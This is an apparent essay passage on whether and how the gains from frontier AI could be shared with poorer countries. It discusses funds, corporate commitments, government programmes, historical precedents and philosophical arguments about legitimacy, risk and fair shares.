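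Two existing funds show how legal terms affect the security of payments. Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from its oil money, typically $1,000–2,000, but the state can reduce or pause it in a budget crisis. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays each member $3,000–6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law protects the payments. Nobody has tried a fund like these across borders.

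A poor country can't easily build such a fund from its own companies. In the model that Growiec and colleagues use, the income from foreign-owned machines and AI leaves the country. If foreigners own nearly all the productive capital, the government has little to distribute among its citizens, however evenly it does so. The model leaves out income a country earns from capital abroad, which is what a global fund would provide.

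The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is the closest thing to a large fund with a worldwide purpose. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the foundation's stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion. If the foundation sold 4% of that stake each year and gave the money to people in extreme poverty, each person would get about $6.40 a year. The foundation has not promised to do this, and it chooses its own causes.

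OpenAI's history also shows that such commitments can change. Its early investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and any profit beyond that would go to the non-profit. O'Keefe and colleagues cited this cap as one model for a windfall clause. In October 2025 the company removed the cap, and the non-profit got a stake of about 26% instead. The non-profit may end up with more money this way, unless profits become so large that most of them would have exceeded the cap, which is when a windfall clause would matter most.

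### How much each person would get

OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $105 billion in August 2026 (You and Bye 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). OpenAI's alone was $50 billion in October, corrected down from higher figures (Mills 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). A round $100 billion is therefore a reasonable starting point.

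The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) counts 811 million people who live on less than $3 a day. One percent of $100 billion is $1 billion, or $1.23 a year for each of them, before delivery costs.

| AI revenue per year | Yearly payment per person at 1% | Yearly payment per person at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1.23 | $12 |
| $1 trillion | $12 | $123 |
| $10 trillion | $123 | $1,233 |

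The poverty line is $1,095 a year, and a dollar buys more in a poor country than in the United States, so $123 would be a substantial gain for someone below that line. But a single year's payment of $1.23 is worth almost nothing.

Giving each of these people a dollar a day would cost about $296 billion a year. If 1% of AI revenue were shared, that revenue would have to reach almost $30 trillion, or a quarter of today's world output, to cover the cost. At 10%, it would have to reach $3 trillion. The two companies' combined revenue grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, and if it tripled every year it would pass $1 trillion in about two years. It couldn't keep tripling for long after that, because it would exceed what customers could spend. Whether sharing money works therefore depends partly on whether AI transforms the economy and partly on whether governments or companies would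 accept a rate well above 1%.

Until then, the money would probably do more good if donors concentrated it. A billion dollars is too little to raise the incomes of 811 million people, but it would connect about 5.6 million people to electricity at $180 each.

### Free accounts and national programmes

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that technology can sometimes help people more than money does, especially foreign aid, which comes with conditions and distortions. Their example is the three-point seat belt, which spread around the world after Volvo opened its patent in 1959 so that other carmakers could use the design for free.

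Each extra download of an open-weight model costs the developer almost nothing, just as Volvo paid nothing when other carmakers installed its seat belt design. But a free account on a company's own servers uses compute every time someone asks a question, so companies ration free use.

Companies are more generous where they hope to win paying customers. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheaper paid plan. Google offered customers of the Indian phone company Jio 18 free months of its own paid plan. OpenAI's first free years ended in November 2026, and those users then had to pay or go back to the basic free version. India has hundreds of millions of internet users who may one day subscribe, so companies have much more reason to make these offers there than in Chad, which has far fewer.

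Companies also make agreements with governments. In May 2025 OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries, which offers help with local data centres and versions of ChatGPT adapted to each country. In return, OpenAI asks partner countries to invest in its wider network of data centres, including those in the United States. Early partners included the United Arab Emirates, Norway and the United Kingdom, all of them rich. Anthropic made a smaller agreement with Rwanda in late 2025, which included a tutor built on Claude and training for up to 2,000 teachers. These announcements describe plans and numbers of accounts, so they are much weaker evidence of benefit than the trials of Rori in Ghana and PROMPTS in Kenya.

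The American government's scheme is mainly a sales programme. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to help groups of companies sell complete packages of American AI abroad, from chips and cloud services to models and applications. The government can support these deals with loans, guarantees and insurance. Cheap finance could help countries that borrow at 18%, but they would still have to pay for the package and would then depend on American suppliers. The Commerce Department also requires licences for many chip exports, including, since November 2026, sales to local companies in Malaysia and Brazil.

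China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with its headquarters in Shanghai. A year later, the Chinese government was offering poorer countries training and infrastructure while seeking more influence over global rules for AI, according to *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026). A former president of Mongolia told the summit that his country was ready to develop AI with China. These offers and speeches show demand for Chinese help, but not how much help any country has received. China's largest contribution to poorer countries' access so far has probably been its companies' open-weight models, which any country can use without joining an organisation.

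### Why a government with compute would share it

Governments that hold most of the compute have selfish reasons to share its benefits. Sharing can win customers for their companies, keep allies from buying elsewhere, and perhaps persuade rivals to give up dangerous AI projects. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe proposes that a group of countries, probably led by the United States, agree on safety rules and on preventing the spread of dangerous AI. Members would get a share of the benefits to compensate them for complying.

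The Marshall Plan is an encouraging precedent. Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion, or nearly 5% of one year's American output, partly to limit Soviet influence. The same share today would be about $1.5 trillion, far more than any AI fund now proposed. But the money went to countries that mattered in the rivalry with the Soviet Union, and most of them were already industrialized.

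The same is likely to happen with AI safety agreements. China could offer to stop a frontier project, Taiwan and the Netherlands could offer control over parts of the chip supply, and Malaysia could offer stricter checks on smuggling. Most low-income countries have no frontier project to give up and few chips to account for, so a government that shares AI only in exchange for safety has little to gain from a deal with them. It might want their minerals or their votes in international bodies, but it can usually buy those more cheaply than by sharing AI.

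If the United States shares AI through an online service, it can monitor use and cut off anyone who breaks the agreement. This makes sharing safer for the United States but gives countries that receive an offer a reason to distrust it. They could rely more on something the United States could not take back, such as the weights of a strong model or control over how companies use one. But handing that over would mean sharing power as well as benefits, which governments are much less willing to do.

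Phased agreements can reduce this problem. Each side takes a small step that it can reverse, then checks that the other has done the same. International inspectors could help, and so could deposits held by a neutral party, which a side would forfeit if it cheated. None of these would help much if one country became so strong through AI that it no longer feared any penalty.

Wiaterek and Snoeij see the American and Chinese offers as soft-power rivalry, much like foreign aid, in which poorer countries have to choose a side. They fear that such deals strengthen the two powers even when recipients benefit in the short term. But a country with two offers can also ask for better terms. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India is well placed to do this, since it is OpenAI's second-largest market and an important one for Google. Smaller countries would have to bargain as a group to get similar attention.

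### What earlier agreements delivered

Governments have promised to share the benefits of advanced technology before. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but it never became a large supplier of fuel. Countries mostly got reactors and uranium directly from the United States, the Soviet Union and other suppliers, which chose the countries they supplied.

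Small, specialised uses of nuclear technology have spread much more widely than nuclear power. American help brought research reactors to dozens of countries, including what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The IAEA still spends roughly $100 million a year on technical help for about 150 countries, an average of less than $1 million each. The money pays for things such as radiotherapy training, and in the 1990s the agency helped Zanzibar get rid of the tsetse fly by releasing sterilised males. But South Africa is the only African country that runs a nuclear power station.

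Sharing nuclear technology also helped spread weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. The main suppliers responded by agreeing on stricter export rules. A serious attack using a shared AI model could lead suppliers to tighten their rules in the same way, and countries that had done nothing wrong would lose access too.

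In 1982, governments agreed to share future wealth from the deep seabed. In the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, they declared minerals under the open ocean the "common heritage of mankind". Mining companies would have to share their income and sell their technology on fair terms to poorer countries that wanted to mine. The United States and several other rich countries refused to join. In 1994, governments dropped the technology requirement, and most of those countries then joined, although the United States never did.

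By 2025 no company had begun commercial mining under these rules, so there was no income to share. The rules also reserve some mining areas for poorer countries, but a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, gained access to reserved areas through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. In 2025 the company applied to the American government for permission to mine outside the international system.

O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to sign the Windfall Clause before anyone knows who will profit. The seabed mining rules were also written early, and the countries with the most to lose had them rewritten before anyone had made a profit. A contract under national law would be harder to escape than a treaty that a government can decline to ratify, but a company's owners could still try to renegotiate it.

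Under the Nagoya Protocol, which governments adopted in 2010, a company that wants to develop a product from the genetic resources of a country's plants, animals or microbes must first get consent and agree on a share of the benefits. South Africa's rooibos tea industry, for example, agreed in 2019 to pay the Khoi and San peoples, who first knew the plant's uses, 1.5% of the price farmers receive. The first payment was about 12 million rand, or roughly $700,000. But Wiaterek and Snoeij conclude that poorer countries usually get little of the benefit from research on their genetic resources.

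Scientists can now download a gene's sequence from a public database without asking the country it came from. In February 2025 governments opened the Cali Fund to close this gap. They invited companies that profit from such data to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, but months later the fund had received nothing. Proposals for sharing AI income suggest similar rates, and companies would have much the same reasons for not paying.

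Flu vaccines offer a better example. Laboratories around the world send flu samples to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), and vaccine makers need these samples every year. Under a 2011 agreement, companies that use the network together pay about $28 million a year towards preparing for pandemics, with larger companies paying more. Some have also promised the WHO a share of the vaccines they make in a pandemic. These companies pay because they would find it hard to make their products without the network. AI companies depend on poorer countries for much less, but they do want customers, sites for data centres and, increasingly, recordings and texts in languages that the internet barely covers. An agreement to share AI's benefits would therefore be most likely to last if poorer countries made access to these conditional on it.

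## Does unequal benefit undermine the legitimacy of frontier AI?

Poorer countries have little power to bargain for a share of AI's benefits, but they may still have a moral claim to one. If they do, and nobody can honour that claim, the companies building frontier AI may have no right to continue.

### Legitimacy, acceptance and justice

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of "legitimate". An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has a right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. The sociologist Max Weber used the word only for people's beliefs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010).

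Whether the public accepts a company's authority is a separate question from whether the company has a right to it. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) gives the example of social media platforms, which gave far more people a way to speak and organise, yet the public came to question why a few firms should decide what everyone sees. Abiri concludes that being useful does not give a company authority. Wide use of AI is therefore weak evidence that its developers are acting rightly.

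Justice is a stricter standard than legitimacy. The philosopher John Rawls held that an institution can be legitimate but unjust, as when a fairly elected parliament passes an unfair tax. Buchanan and Keohane argue that legitimacy should not depend on full justice, because people disagree too much about what justice requires to support any institution on that basis, and because progress towards justice needs working institutions. In their view, an institution is illegitimate if it commits serious and persistent injustice, chiefly violations of basic human rights.

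By that standard, keeping an unfairly large share of the gains does not by itself make an AI company illegitimate. The case against frontier AI needs a further argument, usually that it endangers people who gain little from it.

### Can a private company be legitimate?

Buchanan and Keohane were writing about bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), which make rules for countries. Few people would ask whether an ordinary business, such as a bakery, has a right to rule. AI developers are a harder case because they decide what their models will refuse to do for users in every country. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) argues that training a model to follow chosen values exercises power over its users, because it removes options from them.

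Companies that hold such power often copy government procedures. Meta, for example, set up an Oversight Board that hears appeals and publishes its reasons, much like a court. Abiri accepts that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary. But they cannot justify the company's holding that power.

A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot is not subject to these rules. If frontier AI endangers her, the company's legitimacy depends on whether it may expose her to that danger, rather than on a right to rule. This wider sense of legitimacy can apply to any company, even a bakery that stores explosives.

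Public ownership would not resolve the legitimacy problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that both corporate and national projects run into legitimacy problems once their decisions could affect all of humanity. A company offers little guarantee that it will share the benefits broadly, and a national project lets one country decide for everyone. According to the paper, a joint project of several democracies would raise fewer problems, although the Malawian farmer would have no vote in that either.

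### The argument from risk

The argument that connects unequal benefit with legitimacy runs as follows:

1. Frontier AI development exposes everyone to a serious risk.
2. Nobody may expose other people to a serious risk without either their consent or a fair share of the benefit for them.
3. Most people have not consented.
4. Most people cannot get a fair share of the benefit.
5. So frontier AI development is unjustified.

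If the first four statements are true, the conclusion follows. The argument doesn't require equal shares, and it would not apply to a harmless technology, no matter how unequal its benefits were.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Häggström (2025), compares AI developers to a taxi driver who wants to jump the car over a drawbridge as it opens. The jump would save five minutes and has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the developers, the driver asks the passengers first. Häggström believes that the risk of AI wiping out humanity is already well into double-digit percentages, and that developers should have to show otherwise before they release a model.

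*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on the judgements of 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. Even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for every risk and above 10% for five of them. Many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. According to the study, the harm falls on users and the wider community, who have little recourse, while competition discourages the companies responsible from taking precautions.

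These are judgements, and the study found them consistent with estimates from forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten, so a risk that the experts put at 10% could be nearer 1%. Some of the 24 risks come from how people use existing models and would remain even if nobody trained another.

A developer can also reply that its rivals would build the same model anyway, so its own work adds little danger. This may be true of any one company, but it can't be true of all of them together, and it doesn't excuse a government that could restrain them all.

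People disagree about how much risk from AI is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström points out that such a limit is dangerous if developers apply it to each new model. At 2% per release, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49% (0.98³⁵). The size of the risk is very uncertain, but few people would call even a 1% chance of extinction trivial.

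### Why consent alone cannot be the test

The philosopher Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that other considerations can override this right. He tries out a series of rules to find when they do.

Hansson looks at the whole system of risks, in which people can exchange them. You may drive near me if I may drive near you, and a factory that makes things you use may put me at risk if one that makes things I use puts you at risk. Judging each risk separately can permit too much or too little. If we allowed any risk whose total benefits outweigh it, a factory could poison its neighbours as long as its distant customers gained enough. If each person had to gain from every risk that others impose on her, cars would be banned, because a stranger's driving in Stockholm is of no use to the other people on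 the road.

Even a system that benefits everyone can be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which one class lives in safety while the other does dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He concludes that a system of risks must benefit each person exposed to it and also be equitable. A world in which everyone shares the dangers of AI and a few people take nearly all the profit would be uncomfortably similar to his imaginary society.

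One objection to requiring individual consent is that people expose one another to risks all the time without asking. If everyone had to agree, anyone could block anything, and Hansson warns of "a society of stalemates". Häggström accepts this objection and asks for collective consent to large technologies, through democratic elections, instead of individual consent. This weakens the demand for consent but does not affect the demand for a fair share of the benefits.

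Critics of AI could object that sharing benefits does not give anyone permission to endanger people. In Hansson's driving example, people put each other at risk and all gain the same freedom in return. Frontier AI has no such exchange, because the farmer in Malawi does nothing that endangers an engineer in California. She might reasonably ask for a larger benefit than a driver would, or for a say in the decision as well.

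Most people have not consented even in Häggström's collective sense. Companies can cite acceptance of their terms of service as consent, but by Microsoft's estimate, more than four-fifths of the world's working-age people did not use generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that even users' acceptance of a digital company's terms means little, because users have no authority to agree on behalf of the other people their choice affects, and their consent counts only if they have a reasonable alternative.

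Governments cannot easily consent on everyone's behalf either. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a government which abuses its citizens cannot confer legitimacy, and that a weak democracy may join a body like the WTO only because staying out would be ruinous. Strong democracies answer to their own voters and tend to neglect foreigners. An American election centered on AI would come closer to what Häggström wants, but Malawians could not vote in it.

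Coal is a poor precedent for AI developers to rely on. People never consented to the burning of coal either, and poorer countries now cite the resulting climate change as a grievance.

### What counts as a fair share

Whether people can get a fair share depends on what fairness requires, and philosophers and economists disagree about that. Imagine that AI brings 8 million people $1 million a year each, while the other 8 billion or so gain $50 a year each. The winners, one person in a thousand, receive about 95% of the gain. Everyone also faces the same risk from AI, and in one version of the case each person would need $20 a year to be willing to bear it. In another version they would need $200. (Asking what people would *pay* to avoid the risk would make poor people's lives look cheap, because they have less to spend.)

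In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. With a $20 risk nobody loses, so frontier AI passes this test. With a $200 risk, nearly 8 billion people are each $150 worse off, for a total of about $1.2 trillion. The winners gain about $8 trillion, so they could cover this loss, and frontier AI passes again even if they pay nothing. The test is useful for measuring the size of the gain, but compensation that is never paid does not help the people who lose.

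Hansson's own example shows another weakness of relying on totals. A manager can either send a repairman into a factory where he has a 90% chance of dying, or vent gas that gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending him in means 0.9 expected deaths instead of ten, but a reasonable manager might still refuse to put one person at such high risk.

T. M. Scanlon, another philosopher, holds that we should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, which means comparing individual complaints one at a time. A levy of 10% on the winners' gains would raise $800 billion, or about $100 for everyone else, which would triple their $50. The farmer's complaint against letting the winners keep everything seems much stronger than a millionaire's complaint against the levy. By contrast, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the view of the philosopher Richard Miller, who looks at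 how much a principle costs each person in absolute terms, whatever others gain. On his view, the $100,000 a year that each winner would pay could be too much to ask.

If nobody could share any more of the benefits, the farmer would have to compare frontier AI with no frontier AI. With a $20 risk, she would gain $30 overall and have no reasonable complaint, but with a $200 risk she would have one.

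Rawls argued that a society should allow inequality only if it works to the greatest benefit of its worst-off members. Charles Beitz extends this principle to the whole world, and Thomas Pogge has made similar arguments about global institutions. If the principle applies globally, the case as it stands is unjust because the levy would help the poorest. Investors might respond by developing less AI, but the poorest would still be better off with the levy unless it eliminated two-thirds of all the gains.

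Rawls limited the difference principle to the members of one state. If all the winners from AI were American, he would judge the inequality by how the poorest Americans fared. Richer societies would still have a duty to help a very poor one until it could run its own affairs justly, but not to share every later gain. He also applied the principle to a society's main institutions as a whole, so a technology with unequal benefits could be acceptable if the tax system made up for it.

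Other philosophers care only that everyone has enough. If enough means the $3-a-day poverty line, a gain of $50 a year lifts only people who were already close to the line out of poverty. Giving everyone below the line an extra dollar a day would cost less than 4% of what the winners gain, and on this view the winners could keep the rest.

Finally, the political theorist Robert Goodin argues that everyone whose interests a decision might affect should have a say in it. Frontier AI fails this standard even if the winners share the benefits equally, because the other 8 billion people have no say in decisions about it.

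The table gives the result for each standard. "Refused" means that the winners could share more but do not.

| Standard | Sharing refused, $20 risk | Sharing impossible, $20 risk | Sharing impossible, $200 risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners could compensate losers (Kaldor and Hicks) | Justified | Justified | Justified |
| Justifiable to each person (Scanlon) | Unjustified | Justified | Unjustified |
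| Priority to the worst off worldwide (Beitz, Pogge) | Unjustified | Justified | Unjustified |
| Priority to the worst off in one state (Rawls) | Justified if the winners' state shares with its own poorest | Justified | Unjustified |
| Enough for everyone | Unjustified while anyone has too little | Justified | Unjustified if safety is part of having enough |
| A say for everyone concerned (Goodin) | Unjustified | Unjustified | Unjustified |

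### Claims that do not depend on risk

Even a perfectly safe technology might come with a duty to share it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies that transform many areas of life. As a warning, they cite the Chamberlen family of London, who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. The forceps could have saved mothers and babies who died during that time.

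Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments and do not claim that any of them is decisive alone:

- People have human rights to essentials such as health and education, and may need technology to secure them.
- Those who can do enormous good at little cost to themselves ought to do it.
- A person's place of birth largely determines her prospects, which is unfair, and technology can reduce the unfairness.
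- Inventors build on knowledge that people all over the world have accumulated, and owe something in return.
- The rules of the world economy favour rich countries, and those who benefit should help to correct this.

The human rights claim covers the most urgent needs but ends once those needs are met. The duty to do good when it costs little has no such limit, but a developer could reply that building frontier AI is very expensive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost is small compared with the possible gains. The argument about shared knowledge seems especially strong for language models, because companies train them on text written by millions of people.

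Under these arguments, inventors may keep more than others but cannot claim all the benefit. In most cases everyone must also receive something "significant", which $50 a year may not be. The arguments don't settle who must provide it. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assigning a duty to an institution only because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that when governments fail to act, some of the responsibility passes to those who can. AI developers have a closer connection to the problem than a rich bystander, since they create the risk and have promised to share the benefit.

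### What developers have promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The company also says its primary duty is to humanity and commits to avoiding uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) notes that Google DeepMind has a similar mission, and Anthropic describes its purpose as the long-term benefit of humanity.

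Such promises matter under Buchanan and Keohane's test of institutional integrity, which casts doubt on the legitimacy of any institution whose performance differs greatly from its declared goals. In their example, the WTO would weaken its claim to legitimacy if it promised the gains from trade to all its members but kept adopting policies that excluded the weaker ones. By the same reasoning, an AI company that promises to benefit everyone and then serves mainly rich customers has a legitimacy problem that an ordinary software company does not.

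The companies' promises are too vague to break outright because they give no amounts or dates, and no outside body judges whether they have been kept. Buchanan and Keohane suggest checking whether an institution publishes the information outsiders would need to judge it, since they often can't tell directly whether it delivers what it promised. Anthropic's figures on Claude use by country are a start. A company could also publish how much of its computing serves poorer countries, at what prices, and what its free users can't do.

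### What poorer countries ask for

In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) call on richer countries to redistribute resources and to include Global Majority countries in decisions that now exclude most of them, such as those behind the OECD's AI principles. They use "Global Majority" for economically marginalized countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania.

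Governments' plans put more weight on benefit. The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 covers development, skills and infrastructure, the control of risks, and cooperation with companies and other countries. The risks it lists include unequal access to AI and harm to the environment and to African values. By July 2025, 13 African countries had national AI strategies or draft policies. The Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a UN panel proposed a shared framework for developing AI responsibly.

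National laws can give people some say over AI in their own country. In December 2024, four merged AI bills passed their second reading in Nigeria's House of Representatives. Such a law could control how companies use AI in Lagos but could not stop a training run in Texas.

Receiving benefits from AI and having a voice in decisions about it are not substitutes. A company that offers a free AI tutor still decides which languages it supports and when to withdraw it, and giving people a seat at a conference does not teach them to read. But a voice can help people protect their benefits, because those who take part in a decision can object before someone drops a promise. Buchanan and Keohane describe how the World Bank has traditionally answered mainly to its largest donors, which did not ensure that the people living under its policies had any real part in making them.

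Buchanan and Keohane reject Goodin's kind of standard for now, because the world has no global public or institutions that could run a global democracy. They ask for the continuing consent of democratic states and enough openness that journalists, researchers and campaigners can challenge an institution's goals as well as its performance. Abiri adds that bodies people already recognise should make the rules, and that anyone with a complaint should get an impartial review. An AI developer could meet many of these conditions without giving everyone in the world a vote.

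### Would stopping be worse for the poor?

Halting frontier AI would also deprive poor people of some benefits. The children in Ghana who learned maths from Rori gained from models that rich companies had built. The poor may even have more reason than the rich to accept the risks of AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country. A parent there might accept a risk that a parent in Sweden would refuse, if it could bring better medicine.

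This reply is serious but limited. A pause in frontier training would leave today's models running, so poorer countries would keep the tutors and health services they already have but lose future improvements. That loss would grow with time, because developers use stronger models to make small ones cheaper and better. The reply also depends on the improvements reaching that parent. Even if she would accept the gamble, that is a better reason to ask her than for an engineer in San Francisco to decide for her.

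Defenders of frontier AI can also argue that an unequal gain is still a gain. If everyone ends up better off after allowing for the risk, stopping would make the poorest worse off merely to keep others from getting rich, which would be hard to defend to the poorest. But some people may lose outright. Korinek and Stiglitz showed how countries that mainly sell cheap labour could become poorer, and a call-centre worker who loses her job may gain very little from a free chatbot. Even where everyone gains, being better off than with no AI at all is too low a standard if the winners could easily have shared more.

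### If sharing really is impossible

Many philosophers accept that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. On this view, if no company or government could share the benefits of AI widely, none of them would be wrong or deserve blame for failing to do so.

Developers who cannot share the benefits of frontier AI fairly may lose their permission to develop it. A driver who cannot afford insurance has done nothing wrong by being poor, but he still may not drive, because insurance is a condition of driving even for people who cannot afford it. Similarly, if exposing people to risk without their consent is acceptable only when they receive a fair share of the benefit, a developer who cannot provide that share may not expose them to the risk.

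The impossibility of sharing can count for or against developers, depending on what else could justify the risk. In the version of the case with a $20 risk, everyone comes out ahead without any sharing, so most of the standards permit frontier AI, and its developers can fairly say that they have done all they could. With a $200 risk, most people come out behind, and because sharing is impossible, the developers' only defense is that the winners gained more than the losers lost.

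Developers who believe they can't share the benefits therefore have a strong reason to reduce the risk. Making AI safe enough to cut the farmer's risk from $200 to $20 would help her more than the 10% levy, which would give her only $100. These developers could also seek collective consent, which would justify the risk in a different way.

None of this helps a company or government that could share but doesn't want to. A company that sincerely believed sharing was impossible would have to stop saying that it builds frontier AI for the benefit of all humanity.
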